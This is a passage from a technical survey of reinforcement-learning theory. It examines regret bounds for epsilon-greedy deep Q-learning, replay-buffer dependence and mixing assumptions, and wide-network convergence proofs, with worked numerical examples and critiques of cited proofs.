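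The last term accounts for the reward lost to random actions, but it is too small when exploration can occur at every step. Suppose each right action gives a reward of 1 and a single wrong action ends all further reward. With H = 20, two actions and ε = 0.01, a greedy policy that is always right receives 20. Its epsilon-greedy version loses 1.02 of this on average, but εH is only 0.2. The same term is correct in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) because the total reward of an episode is capped at 1 there. Replacing H with H² in this term corrects the bound without changing the power of T.

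The Bellman errors Γ_h are the hard part of the regret to bound. An optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to Q̂_h wherever data are scarce, large enough to raise the estimate to its target or above. Then Γ_h ≤ 0 everywhere, so its expectation under π∗ cannot increase the bound. The remaining error is the overestimate at state-action pairs the agent visits, and each visit supplies data that shrink the bonus. Epsilon-greedy exploration does not control the sign of Γ_h. The network can undervalue a region that the optimal policy passes through, and the low values then keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct them.

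Optimism works very well when Q-functions are linear in known features, where regret grows like √T. It is much harder to combine with neural networks because the standard bonuses rely on fixed features, whereas a network learns its features from the data. Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier optimistic analysis, for networks wide enough to behave like linear models, needs a width of order T¹³, or 10³⁹ for a thousand episodes. Epsilon-greedy value iteration needs only least squares, while the known methods with worst-case guarantees for general function classes must, according to Dann and colleagues, solve difficult non-convex problems or sample from intractable distributions.

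### The price of coverage on a continuous state space

Without control of the sign, Liu and colleagues replace each Bellman error by its largest absolute value. Regression controls only the mean square over the data, so they need a link between the two. Let μ̄ be the average distribution of the samples in the minibatch, and let G be the set of pairs on which |Γ_h| comes within δ of its maximum. Then

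max |Γ_h| ≤ ‖Γ_h‖_{L²(μ̄)} / √μ̄(G) + δ

where ‖·‖_{L²(μ̄)} is the root mean square under μ̄. Their Lemma 3 puts μ̄(G) at no less than order (ε/A)^H in the worst case. For easier tasks they replace H by a constant κ between 1 and H, the myopia constant, which they write as K. Moving from the average error to the largest therefore multiplies the bound by (ε/A)^{−κ/2}. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, this factor is 4.5 for κ = 1 and 3.2 million for κ = 10.

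The proof of Lemma 3 does not work on a continuous state space, although the theorem assumes one. It sets δ = 0, which can shrink G to a single state-action pair, and then computes that pair's probability by summing over discrete paths. If the states have a density, any single pair has probability zero. Even with finitely many states, the proof drops the transition probabilities and keeps only the action probabilities, so it understates how hard it is to reach states that depend on chance transitions. The proof also needs single pairs to have positive probability, but a corollary to Lemma 5 later assumes that μ̄ has a density in order to carry the network's approximation error over to the data.

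For the worst case there is a simple repair, which avoids the largest error altogether. Dann and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole episodes. Divide the probability of an episode under any policy by its probability under an epsilon-greedy one. The transition probabilities cancel, and each of the H actions contributes at most A/ε. It follows that

E_π∗|Γ_h| ≤ (A/ε)^{H/2} ‖Γ_h‖_{L²(μ̄)}

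on any state space, and the same holds for the greedy policy. This is the same change of distribution as in the analysis of fitted Q-iteration, and the price is the one in the theorem for κ = H. For a smaller κ, one has to assume that neither policy visits any region more than (A/ε)^κ times as often as the data do. So κ amounts to a concentrability coefficient on a logarithmic scale. Epsilon-greedy exploration guarantees coverage only at the worst-case price, and a better rate needs a coverage assumption much like the earlier ones.

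The density condition still applies, and it introduces a constant into the bound on the approximation error. If the data fill only a tenth of the range in each of ten dimensions, the bound grows by a factor of about 300. Liu and colleagues note that bounding the largest approximation error instead avoids the condition but requires the target function to be continuous.

### The best epsilon and the resulting rates

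With T episodes, the regression error has order T^{−α/(2α+d)}, the same rate as for fitted Q-iteration. Ignoring logarithms and powers of H, the average regret per episode is then at most of order

(A/ε)^{κ/2} · T^{−α/(2α+d)} + ε

More exploration improves the first term and worsens the second. They balance when ε^{(κ+2)/2} is proportional to T^{−α/(2α+d)}, so the best ε shrinks like T^{−2α/((2α+d)(κ+2))}. The average regret shrinks at the same rate, which gives

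Regret(T) ≲ T^{1 − 2α/((2α+d)(κ+2))}

If α = 5 and d = 10, the regression error falls as T^{−1/4}. With κ = 1, the regret grows as T^{5/6} and the average regret falls as T^{−1/6}, so halving the average takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many episodes. With κ = 10, the regret grows as T^{23/24}, and halving the average takes 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many.

For Barron functions, a hidden layer with width of order √T gives a regression error of order T^{−1/4} in any dimension, up to a logarithmic factor. The regret is then of order T^{(2κ+3)/(2κ+4)}. This matches the Besov rate at α = d/2, so the exponents in the example are again 5/6 and 23/24. For the 28,224 pixel values of the Atari input, a Besov function would need a smoothness of 14,112 to reach the same rate. The Barron rate is possible because Barron spaces contain far fewer functions, and Liu and colleagues do not test whether the Bellman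 targets of any real task belong to one.

| Setting | Regret grows as | Episodes needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism, linear Q-functions | T^(1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Besov, α → ∞, κ = 1 | T^(2/3) | 8 times |
| Besov, α = 5, d = 10, κ = 1 | T^(5/6) | 64 times |
| Barron, κ = 1 | T^(5/6) | 64 times |
| Besov, α → ∞, κ = 10 | T^(11/12) | 4,096 times |
| Besov, α = 5, d = 10, κ = 10 | T^(23/24) | 17 million times |
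| Besov, α = 5, d = 100, κ = 1 | T^(32/33) | 8.6 billion times |

The formula for ε can also give values above 1, which are not valid probabilities. Liu and colleagues note that this stops once T is large. With H = 20, two actions, α = 5, d = 10 and all unknown constants set to 1, T must reach about 640,000 episodes for κ = 1 and 1.7 × 10¹⁵ for κ = 10.

Using the formula requires knowing T, α and κ in advance. The 2015 Atari agent instead lowered ε to 0.1 and held it there. At a constant ε, the term εHT grows linearly in T, so the theorem does not give that agent sublinear regret. Zhang and colleagues do analyse a decaying ε, but their proof is about convergence rather than regret.

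### What the myopia constant measures

Liu and colleagues take the idea behind κ from Dann and colleagues, who analyse nearly the same algorithm with a general class of functions. Dann and colleagues ask how easily an exploring agent can discover that its greedy policy π is not the best. For an alternative policy π′, let c ≥ 1 be the smallest number such that, for every candidate Q-function, the mean squared Bellman error under π or π′ is at most c times its value under the exploration policy. The myopic exploration gap is the largest value of

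(V^π′ − V^π) / √c

over all alternatives π′, where V is the expected reward of an episode. For the gap to be large, some alternative must be clearly better than π and also close enough for random actions to find it. It does not have to be the optimal policy.

If every policy in a set of suboptimal policies has a gap of at least g, the agent uses policies from that set in at most about H²D/g² episodes, where D is the Bellman Eluder dimension, a complexity measure that is at most the number of state-action pairs for a table. If every policy that is λ worse than optimal has a gap of at least order (ε/A)^{κ/2}λ, the regret is of order T^{(κ+1)/(κ+2)}. The exponent in Liu and colleagues' bound approaches this one as α → ∞.

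Dann and colleagues illustrate the gap with three gridworlds that share the same layout and the same optimal path of 13 steps. In the first, only the goal gives a reward, and some greedy policies have a gap of ½(ε/A)^{H/2}. The second adds a small reward, a "breadcrumb", every B steps along the path. Changing at most B actions is then enough to increase a suboptimal policy's reward, and its gap is at least (ε/A)^{B/2}/(2H). With four actions, ε = 0.1 and B = 3, the factor 1/gap² is 2.7 × 10²¹ without breadcrumbs and at most 43 million with them. In the third, the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal, and once the agent learns to follow them, its gap is as small as in the first gridworld.

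Liu and colleagues refer to this example when they describe κ as small for helpful dense rewards, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats that κ = 1 under dense informative rewards. Liu and colleagues' proof does not establish this. In Dann and colleagues' argument, breadcrumbs help because the agent only has to find a slightly better policy nearby. Liu and colleagues' proof compares the agent directly with the optimal policy, so it requires accurate values along the whole optimal path, which early data do not cover, with or without breadcrumbs.

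Favourable dynamics make κ small in both analyses. If actions do not affect the next state, all policies visit the same states, so only the current action has to be exploratory and κ = 1. This is the contextual bandit problem, where T^{2/3} is the best possible rate for epsilon-greedy exploration. Dann and colleagues show that nearly the same holds if switching actions changes the probability of any next state by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H. A drawback of their regret bound is that it depends on D. Liu and colleagues cite results that the related Eluder dimension is at least exponentially large even for two-layer networks, so they work with smoothness instead.

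The gap can also overstate a task's difficulty. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives an example where the agent only has to take the action that pays 1 at each step. The paper's own measure of difficulty gives a sample complexity of H²A, or 800 for 20 steps and two actions. The gap it calculates for the same task is A^{−H/2}, so 1/gap² is about a million. Training on several tasks can enlarge the gap. In *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (2024), the agent trains on a set of tasks that covers every depth of an episode. A policy that solves the tasks at one depth brings the agent to where exploration for the next depth has to start. With exploration probabilities of 1/h at step h, the gap shrinks as one over the square root of the product of A, H and the number of tasks, rather than exponentially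 in H.

### A combination lock

The worst case is real. Consider a lock with 20 steps and two actions, which opens only if the agent enters the one right sequence. Suppose the greedy action is wrong at every step. At ε = 0.1, the agent takes the right one with probability 0.05, so it opens the lock with probability

0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

per episode. An agent that ignored its estimates and acted at random would succeed with probability 2⁻²⁰, about once in a million episodes. If the greedy action is wrong at only half the steps, the probability at ε = 0.1 is still just 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

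Small certain rewards can be enough to make the greedy policy wrong at every step. In the lower-bound construction of Dann and colleagues, the right sequence gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8 at its last step, and leaving it early gives small certain rewards that total at most 1/8. The agent starts with one sample of every state-action pair. With probability 5/8, its sample of the final reward is zero, which makes leaving look better at every step. All other rewards and transitions are deterministic, so the agent can correct its estimates only by reaching the last step again. This happens with probability (ε/A)^H per episode if the sequence fills the whole episode. By combining many copies of this problem, Dann and colleagues show that the number of bad episodes must grow at least like S/gap², where S is the number of states, so the dependence on the gap in their upper bound cannot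 be improved.

Liu and colleagues stress that regret stays sublinear even for κ = H, which they take as theoretical evidence that deep reinforcement learning is efficient. For the lock, however, this result is informative only when T is extremely large. With κ = 20, halving the average regret takes 2²², or about four million, times as many episodes, even if the Q-functions are infinitely smooth. The theorem explains the success of epsilon-greedy exploration only in tasks that need few exploratory actions in a row, and it has to assume that κ is small for those tasks.

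### Regret results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved closer to the Q-learning update itself, though only with tables. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, prove the first regret bound for classical Q-learning in discounted problems without bonuses or other forms of optimism. With Boltzmann exploration, which makes an action more likely the higher its current estimated value, the bound can come arbitrarily close to linear when the best action is only slightly better than the alternatives. Mixing uniformly random actions with Boltzmann choices gives a bound close to N^{9/10} over N steps, whatever the size of that difference. At this rate, halving the average regret per step takes about a thousand times as many steps.

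Hard exploration still slows convergence to Q∗, even though the exponent 9/10 does not contain κ. The proof requires the agent to keep visiting every state-action pair, and the strength of the contraction towards Q∗ is proportional to the long-run frequency of the least visited pair. As ε decays, this frequency falls and the contraction weakens. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) finds the same trade-off in finite-time error bounds. Q-learning that follows its own exploring policy approaches Q∗ more slowly than Q-learning on data from a fixed, typically uniform policy, both in the bounds and in simulations. But the policy that the agent follows also improves.

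For problems without state transitions, *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025) derives an expression for the expected regret of an entire schedule of ε values under a Bayesian linear model, and chooses the schedule that minimises it. The analysis uses a prior distribution over rewards in place of an unknown κ. All of these guarantees also assume a fixed environment. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) considers a bandit whose rewards change once, after a long period in which one arm was best. The agent's running average for that arm stays high long after the change, and the worst-case regret is at least T/8 for every choice of ε.

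### The advice on width and depth

Liu and colleagues also use their theorem to guide network design. It requires a depth of order log T and a width of order T^{d/(2α+d)}, up to a logarithm. They observe that the 2015 Atari agent had five layers and a width of 512, and that log 512 ≈ 6. This agreement is weak evidence because the theorem doesn't specify constant factors, and because the match depends on using natural logarithms, since the base-2 logarithm of 512 is 9.

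The width formula does not fit the Atari agent if d is the number of pixel values. With smoothness α = 5 and T = 100,000 episodes, it gives a width of about 100,000. It would give the agent's width of 512 only if α were nearly 12,000.

They also suggest that, for a fixed number of parameters, rougher Q-functions need wider and shallower networks, but the theorem does not establish this. They derive it by holding the ratio of width to depth at its value in the theorem while choosing the number of parameters freely. In the theorem, however, width and depth are set separately, and the depth is larger for rough functions than for smooth ones. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so it shows that one architecture suffices but not that others do worse. Comparing architectures would require lower bounds or experiments, and the paper has neither.

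### From exact regression to DQN

Liu and colleagues argue that a small training error would add little regret. If the fitted network is within H/√t of the exact minimiser in root mean square, they put the extra regret at order H² log T. Their Lemma 4 gives a larger figure, H²√(T log T) times the coverage factor (A/ε)^{κ/2}. This is still no larger than the main term, up to logarithms and powers of H, so their conclusion holds. But the training error has to keep falling as 1/√t, and the analysis does not show that gradient descent on a non-convex loss achieves this. The completeness assumption also matters, because without it the greedy policy can keep oscillating between alternatives.

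Liu and colleagues justify treating the replayed samples as independent by citing the size of the replay memory. But the policy in each episode depends on the data from all earlier episodes, and sampling at random from the memory does not remove that dependence. The backward sweep adds a second dependence, because the network for step h + 1 has already been trained on the same episodes that supply the next states for the fit at step h.

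Dann and colleagues avoid both problems. They fit to all past data rather than a minibatch, and their concentration argument conditions each episode on all earlier ones, so the episodes need not be independent. Their bound also holds simultaneously for all pairs of candidate functions at steps h and h + 1, so it still applies when a sweep reuses data.

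## Replacing the assumption that replayed samples are independent

In DQN, random draws from the replay buffer weaken the correlation between successive training samples, and a large buffer averages the data over many past policies. In the error bound for fitted Q-iteration, correlation affects how accurate a regression on n samples can be, while the mix of policies affects the concentrability coefficient, which depends on how the samples are distributed. Fan and colleagues handle both effects by assuming independent draws from one fixed distribution. Most results that drop independence address only one of the two effects.

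### How much correlation random draws remove

A simple model gives the size of the first effect. Suppose some quantity along the agent's trajectory has correlation ρ^k between steps that lie k apart, and the buffer holds B consecutive steps. Two different entries picked at random then have an average correlation of about

c = 2ρ / ((1 − ρ)B)

and the mean of n such entries has (1 + (n − 1)c)/n times the variance of a single entry. With ρ = 0.99 and a buffer of one million, c is about 0.0002. For DQN's minibatch of 32, the variance is only 0.6% higher than for independent samples. For the whole buffer it is 199 times higher, so a million transitions pin down the mean about as well as 5,000 independent ones. A single gradient step therefore sees almost independent data, but a regression on the full buffer still pays for the correlation.

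In *Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers*, Di-Castro, Mannor and Di Castro (2022) study the buffer as a random process. According to the summary in *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026), they show that specific sampling schemes can decorrelate a trajectory. According to *Multiscale replay* (2026), they also prove asymptotic convergence for actor-critic algorithms, which train a separate policy alongside the value estimates. An asymptotic result gives no convergence rate, so it does not show how many samples an agent needs.

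### Mixing

Halgryn and colleagues account for the remaining dependence in the error bound. They assume mixing, which means that samples far apart in time become nearly independent at a stated rate. Their measure, τ(k), compares two forecast distributions for the sample k steps ahead, one based on the entire past and the other on none of it. It is the Wasserstein distance between the two, averaged over possible pasts. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A process is exponentially τ-mixing if τ(k) ≤ Ce^{−ck} for some positive constants C and c.

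In the original two-state example, an agent that always moves will alternate between A and B forever. Its current state determines every later one, so the process does not mix. Epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1 makes the process mix, because the agent stays put 5% of the time. The probability of finding it in A after k steps differs from one half by 0.5 × 0.9^k, which falls below 0.01 after 38 steps.

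An older and stricter condition, β-mixing, compares the probabilities of events and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. For example, suppose a point between 0 and 1 jumps halfway towards 0 or 1 at each step, depending on a coin flip. Given its starting point, its position after k steps is one of 2^k evenly spaced values. That set of values has probability one given the start and zero if the start is unknown, so β-mixing fails however large k is. But the values are spread so evenly that τ(k) is only 2^{−k}/3. On bounded spaces, exponential β-mixing implies exponential τ-mixing with the same decay rate c.

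### Order and duplicates in the minibatch

A minibatch keeps the mixing rate of the trajectory if its entries are in their original order and none is repeated. Entries ℓ places apart in the minibatch are then at least ℓ steps apart in the trajectory, and the earlier entries contain no more information than the whole trajectory up to that point. The dependence at lag ℓ is therefore at most τ(ℓ). Sorting the draws from uniform sampling without replacement by time satisfies both conditions, and it does not affect training because the loss is an average over the minibatch.

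This bound captures little of the benefit of replay. After sorting, neighbouring draws in a minibatch of 32 from a buffer of a million lie about 30,000 steps apart on average, but the argument uses a separation of only one step. It shows that sampling does not slow the decay of dependence, but does not use the decorrelation in the simple model above. The bound better suits a second sampler that Halgryn and colleagues propose, which takes contiguous blocks of transitions with gaps between them, because most neighbours in such a minibatch are one step apart.

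Standard DQN samples with replacement, which breaks the argument. The same transition can appear twice in a minibatch, and the first copy then completely determines the second, however far apart they are. Halgryn and colleagues conclude that sampling this way does not guarantee exponentially mixing minibatches. With 32 draws from a million, though, only about one minibatch in 2,000 contains a repeat. Repeats are more common if one treats a whole outer round as a single regression. On the larger reading of the refresh interval, M = 10,000, a round has 320,000 draws, and about 14% of them repeat an earlier one. Each repeat only gives a transition extra weight, so repeats seem to be more of a problem for the proof than for the learning.

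### The slower rate

The theorem keeps most of Fan and colleagues' framework, including exact regression, Bellman completeness and a finite concentrability coefficient, but replaces their sparse networks with fully connected ones. Unlike their framework, it also allows the effective dimension d to be small when the data lie close to a low-dimensional set, such as a curve in a space of a thousand pixel values, even if the target depends on every pixel.

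With s again standing for smoothness, and ignoring logarithms, the regression error changes from

n^{−s/(2s+d)} to n^{−s/(2s+2d)}

when dependent samples replace independent ones. The dimension counts double. To reach an error of e, the first rate requires about e^{−(2+d/s)} samples and the second about e^{−(2+2d/s)}. For an error of 0.1, with all constants set to 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Smoothness s | Effective dimension d | Independent samples | Dependent samples |
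|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10 | 10⁷ | 10¹² |
| 1 | 10 | 10¹² | 10²² |

For s = 2 and d = 4, the dependent rate requires every transition in a buffer of one million, even before the logarithms are included. The theorem has n/(log n)³ in place of n, which raises the requirement from 10⁶ to about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ transitions. For the same s and d, the earlier bound required 1.5 × 10¹⁷ independent samples per round, which becomes about 6 × 10²⁵ dependent samples even without the logarithms.

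Halgryn and colleagues attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size. By their calculation, however, n exponentially mixing samples are equivalent to about n/log n independent ones, which would slow the rate by only a logarithmic factor. The rest of the slowdown comes from how the proof handles the size of the network class. If N is the complexity of that class, roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable networks, the squared estimation error is about N/n for independent samples but becomes about N²/n in the proof for dependent ones. Balancing this against the squared approximation error, which is still N^{−2s/d}, gives N = n^{d/(2s+2d)} and hence the slower rate.

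The square comes from a concentration inequality, which bounds the chance that an average is far from its expected value. The inequality for τ-mixing data has an exponential tail, whereas the usual one for independent data has a thinner, Gaussian tail over the range that matters. As a result, making the bound hold for all candidate networks at once multiplies the deviation by N instead of √N.

The theorem also requires the noise in the targets to be independent of the state and action. This requirement fails in the version of the two-state example where moving from A succeeds half the time, because the target varies only for that move. It holds in deterministic games because they have no noise, but completeness is harder to justify there. The theorem also doesn't cover the dependence between the frozen network and the buffer it has already trained on.

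### Whether the slowdown is necessary

Halgryn and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error but no matching lower bound, so their paper does not show that dependent data must be this much worse.

For β-mixing trajectories, the slower rate can be avoided by keeping only every b-th transition, with b a large enough multiple of log n. The kept transitions are then almost indistinguishable from independent ones, so the theorem for independent samples applies to the n/b that remain. This restores the rate n^{−s/(2s+d)}, up to logarithms. If b = 12 is enough in the example with s = 2 and d = 4, an error of 0.1 takes about 120,000 transitions instead of a million. Since the rate improves even when most of the data is discarded, the slower rate probably reflects the proof technique, at least for β-mixing data. The argument does not cover processes that are only τ-mixing, such as the point that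 jumps halfway.

Choosing b requires some knowledge of how fast the trajectory mixes. *Multiscale replay* contrasts algorithms that skip samples in this way with those that process the buffer in order, and uses a buffer to seek fast convergence without knowing the mixing properties. It studies a general class of stochastic problems, not deep Q-learning in particular.

The order of replay can also matter. *Multiscale replay* cites a 2022 analysis that derives sample-complexity bounds for Q-learning with reverse experience replay, in which the agent works backwards through stored transitions. In a chain of three moves, for example, only the last might give a reward of 1. If the Q-table starts at zero, with γ = 0.5 and α = 1, a forward pass updates the last entry to 1 and leaves the other two at zero, so the first entry changes only on the third pass. A single backward pass sets the entries,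 from last to first, to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. DQN draws its transitions in random order, so bounds that rely on the reverse order do not apply to it.

### Data from past policies

The 2015 agent's full buffer spans either 25 or 400 outer rounds, depending on how one reads the refresh interval. Mixing data from these rounds can improve coverage considerably. Suppose half the buffer's visits to state A come from an older policy that usually stays and half from the current one, which usually moves, both with ε = 0.1 and two actions. The current policy stays in only 5% of its visits, but both actions are equally common in the buffer. More generally, if J policies contributed equal amounts of data, the frequency of any state-action pair under one of them is at most J times its frequency in the buffer. This bound is not guaranteed for policies the agent has not yet tried, which the concentrability coefficient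 must also cover.

Halgryn and colleagues' theorem leaves out this second job, since all its data come from one policy. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Deep Q-Learning*, address it by asking which data distribution determines the network's final weights. They let the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that the weights follow a smooth path, and track the distribution of the state-action pairs used along the way. At each step, all the probability is on the current pair, or spread evenly over the minibatch if replay is used. Under the limiting distribution, the average update is zero and the distribution of states is stationary, meaning that one more step of the environment leaves it unchanged. The analysis allows an environment to have several stationary distributions, so different training runs can end with different ones.

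The network's accuracy therefore depends on which state-action pairs training keeps visiting. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier describe a case in which the agent often visits states where some action is best but never tries that action there. The estimated value of that action can remain badly wrong, which would explain why a trained agent performs well in some tests and poorly in others. A constant ε would prevent the most extreme version of this, because the agent would try every action with some minimum probability.

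They conclude that replay shapes the limiting distribution and makes it richer. Replay plausibly shapes the distribution, but the analysis does not quantify any gain in richness. With a finite buffer and a vanishing learning rate, the weights barely change while the buffer's contents are replaced, so late in training the stored data come from nearly identical policies. Each transition also receives about the same total weight as it would without replay, spread over more updates. Replay can still lead an agent to a different limit by changing how the agent behaves early in training. If the learning rate stays fixed, as it usually does in DQN implementations, the policies that generated the stored data can continue to differ.

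The theorem also assumes that the weights stay bounded, so it cannot rule out divergence, and that the activation functions are twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU. The analysed algorithm has no target network. Ramaswamy and Hüllermeier call the limit a local minimiser of the average squared Bellman loss. This claim is too strong because their update treats the target as a constant, as Q-learning does, and such an update can average to zero at weights that do not minimise the loss.

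### Separate error terms for replay and exploration

*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) separates the effects of replay from the other errors. Deep V-learning trains a network to estimate V(s), the value of a state, with no separate output for each action. To act, the agent uses a model of the environment to predict the reward and next state for each action, then picks the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and discounted next-state value. Robots have used this method to navigate through crowds.

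The analysis breaks down the difference between the new network and an exact Bellman update into six terms. In DQN, several of these terms disappear or play a different role.

| Error term | What it measures | In DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | The gap between the new network and the mean of its training targets | Present |
| Reuse of transitions | The gap between outcomes stored in the buffer and fresh outcomes | Present |
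| Targets | Errors from outdated stored targets or from predicted next states | Absent, since DQN recomputes targets from observed next states |
| Replay | The difference between replayed actions and those of the current policies | Affects coverage but not the mean target |
| Action selection | The effect of acting with a changing network or an imperfect model | Affects coverage but not the mean target |
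| Exploration | The effect of random actions | Affects coverage but not the mean target |

The reuse term captures the error from replaying the same stored outcomes, which mixing does not. In the earlier example, moving from A gives a target of 1 or 3 with equal probability. If the buffer contains only one such move, its stored outcome is off by 1 from the true mean of 2, however often the agent replays it. With 100 independent moves in the buffer, the typical error of their average is 0.1. Kolomeytsev shows that the term is zero if a replayed outcome still has its original distribution given everything else the analysis conditions on. But the current network and the data it collects both depend on past outcomes. The paper does not verify the condition for a buffer that drops its oldest entries while the agent learns.

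For episodes of at most H steps, the expected loss of the final policy is at most a weighted sum of these terms over the last H − 1 outer rounds, plus an initialisation term. Each round moves an error back by one time step, so older errors could affect the final policy only if episodes were longer. The initialisation term vanishes after H − 1 rounds for the same reason.

Pooling data from all time steps also increases the weights, because each time step gets only a share of the common sampling distribution. With a discount factor close to 1 and errors measured in root mean square, the weights add up to at least order H^{5/2}. Sampling each time step separately can reduce this to order H² if coverage is equally good at every step. For H = 100, ignoring constants, this is a reduction from 100,000 to 10,000.

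Kolomeytsev proves that the expected loss goes to zero for a version that can reset the simulator to chosen states, draws a fresh outcome for every sample and has exact scores for each action. For the version with a replay buffer, the bound guarantees this only if all six of its terms go to zero.

### Why exploration biases state values

Exploration enters the bound because a state-value network does not receive the action as an input. It averages over whatever actions the agent took. For an epsilon-greedy agent, the mean target in state s is

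(1 − ε) max_a Q_V(s, a) + ε · average_a Q_V(s, a)

where Q_V(s, a) is the expected reward plus the discounted value V of the next state. An exact Bellman update would return the maximum. The target is therefore too low by ε times the gap between the best and the average action value, and more data cannot remove this bias.

In the original two-state example, the true action values in B are 8 for staying and 2 for moving. With ε = 0.1, the mean target for B is 7.7, even if the network already has the correct values for all states. The bias then grows, because the lower value of B reduces later targets. Repeated exact regression ends at 7.41 for B and 3.66 for A, instead of the correct 8 and 4. The greedy actions are still correct in this case, but they might not be when two actions have nearly equal values.

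Samples from old policies add to the bias. If the buffer contains equal numbers of stay and move actions in A, as in the example above, the mean target for A under the correct state values is 3.5. Samples from the current epsilon-greedy policy alone would give 3.95, and the Bellman update gives 4.

Action-value learning avoids both errors. DQN fits a separate value for each action, and the mean of its target given (s, a) is (T∗Q⁻)(s, a) regardless of why the agent chose a. The target contains the maximum over next actions, so random actions do not lower it. The mixed buffer, which biases a state-value network, gives an action-value network more data on the rarer action.

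### The behaviour policy still has to be stationary

Halgryn and colleagues' theorem assumes that one fixed behaviour policy generated the whole trajectory and that the distribution of states no longer changes over time. DQN violates both assumptions throughout training. A full buffer contains actions chosen by about 250,000 successive versions of the network, and new states keep appearing as the agent improves.

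Halgryn and colleagues acknowledge this gap. An extension would have to control the dependence between samples and the drift of the policy together. They suggest that it might be enough to bound the change caused by each update, instead of the total drift over training, but they do not prove it.

Drift does less harm to action values than to state values, because with action values it changes which states and actions appear in the data but not what the regression estimates. Dann and colleagues' regret proof, which conditions on the past, therefore requires neither stationarity nor mixing. But the proof covers exact regression on all past data, whereas DQN drops its oldest transitions and stops each regression after M gradient steps.

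## Convergence proofs for networks trained by gradient descent

The earlier bounds mostly assume that every outer round ends with the best-fitting network. Gradient descent may not find that network, because a network's squared loss is not convex in the weights. Suppose a network has one ReLU unit with output max(ux, 0) and should output 1 at x = 1. The weight u = 1 fits perfectly, but if training starts at u = −1, the output is 0 and small changes to u leave it at 0, so the gradient is zero and u never changes.

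Q-learning without a frozen target (M = 1) has a second difficulty because each step also changes the target. The updates therefore do not follow the gradient of any fixed loss, and they can diverge with a nonlinear network. Convergence proofs avoid these problems either by making the network so wide that it behaves like a linear model or by starting training close to a solution, where the loss is convex.

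### How width makes a network nearly linear

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, study a network with one hidden layer of w ReLU units:

Q_θ(x) = (1/√w) Σ_i b_i max(u_i · x, 0)

Here x is a vector of length 1 that describes a state-action pair. The signs b_i = ±1 are random and stay fixed, so training changes only the vectors u_i. After each step, the algorithm projects the weights back to within distance B of their random starting point.

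A unit is on if u_i · x is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the output is exactly linear in the weights. A total movement of B spread over w units moves a typical unit by B/√w, so a unit can switch only if u_i · x started within about B/√w of zero. If the data are spread smoothly over the inputs, a fraction of order B/√w of the units start that close. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean squared gap between the network and its linear version is at most this fraction times B², which is of order B³/√w. With B = 1, w = 10,000 and constants set to 1, about 1% of the units can switch and the mean squared gap is at most about 0.01.

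The linear version has fixed features. Each unit contributes the input x if it was on at the start of training and zero if it was off. The inner product of the features of two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel, and it determines how much an update at one input changes the value at the other. For this network at infinite width, it is

K(x, x′) = cos φ · (π − φ)/(2π)

where φ is the angle between x and x′. An update that raises the value at x by 1 also raises the value at an input 60° away by 1/3, and lowers the value at an input 120° away by 1/6. These proportions are the same at the end of training as at the beginning.

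### Three theorems for very wide networks

Cai and colleagues' theorem for Q-learning assumes independent samples from the long-run distribution of a fixed exploration policy. After T updates, each on one new sample, the mean squared distance from the linear model's solution is of order

B²/√T + B³/√w + B^{5/2}/w^{1/4}

This solution is the function that stays the same when we apply T∗ once and project the result back onto the linear class. It equals Q∗ only if Q∗ belongs to that class.

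Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, drop the independence assumption and allow any number of layers. They take samples in order from one trajectory of a fixed policy and assume that the distribution of states approaches its long-run limit exponentially fast. The mean squared error, averaged over the updates, is of order 1/√T + 1/w^{1/6} up to logarithms, plus a term for the distance of Q∗ from the linear class. Dependence between consecutive samples biases each update in proportion to the step size times the mixing time. The relevant mixing time grows only logarithmically with T and w, so this dependence slows the rate only by logarithmic factors.

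*An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Ke, Wen and Zhang, 2024) improves the convergence rate from 1/√T to 1/T. A very wide network has many solutions, because different weights can give the same values on the data. Earlier proofs tracked the distance from the current weights to one fixed solution, which included differences that had no effect on the output. Ke and colleagues instead compare the weights at each step with a solution that differs from them only in directions that affect the output. The linear model has positive curvature in these directions, which gives the faster rate. They replace ReLU with smooth activation functions, which also reduces the required width.

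The next table gives the requirements for a mean squared error of e beyond the approximation error. The examples set all constants to 1 and ignore logarithms.

| Theorem | Width | Samples | Width for e = 0.01 | Samples for e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 1/e⁴ | 1/e² | 10⁸ | 10,000 |
| Xu and Gu | 1/e⁶ | 1/e² | 10¹² | 10,000 |
| Ke and colleagues | 1/e² | 1/e | 10,000 | 100 |

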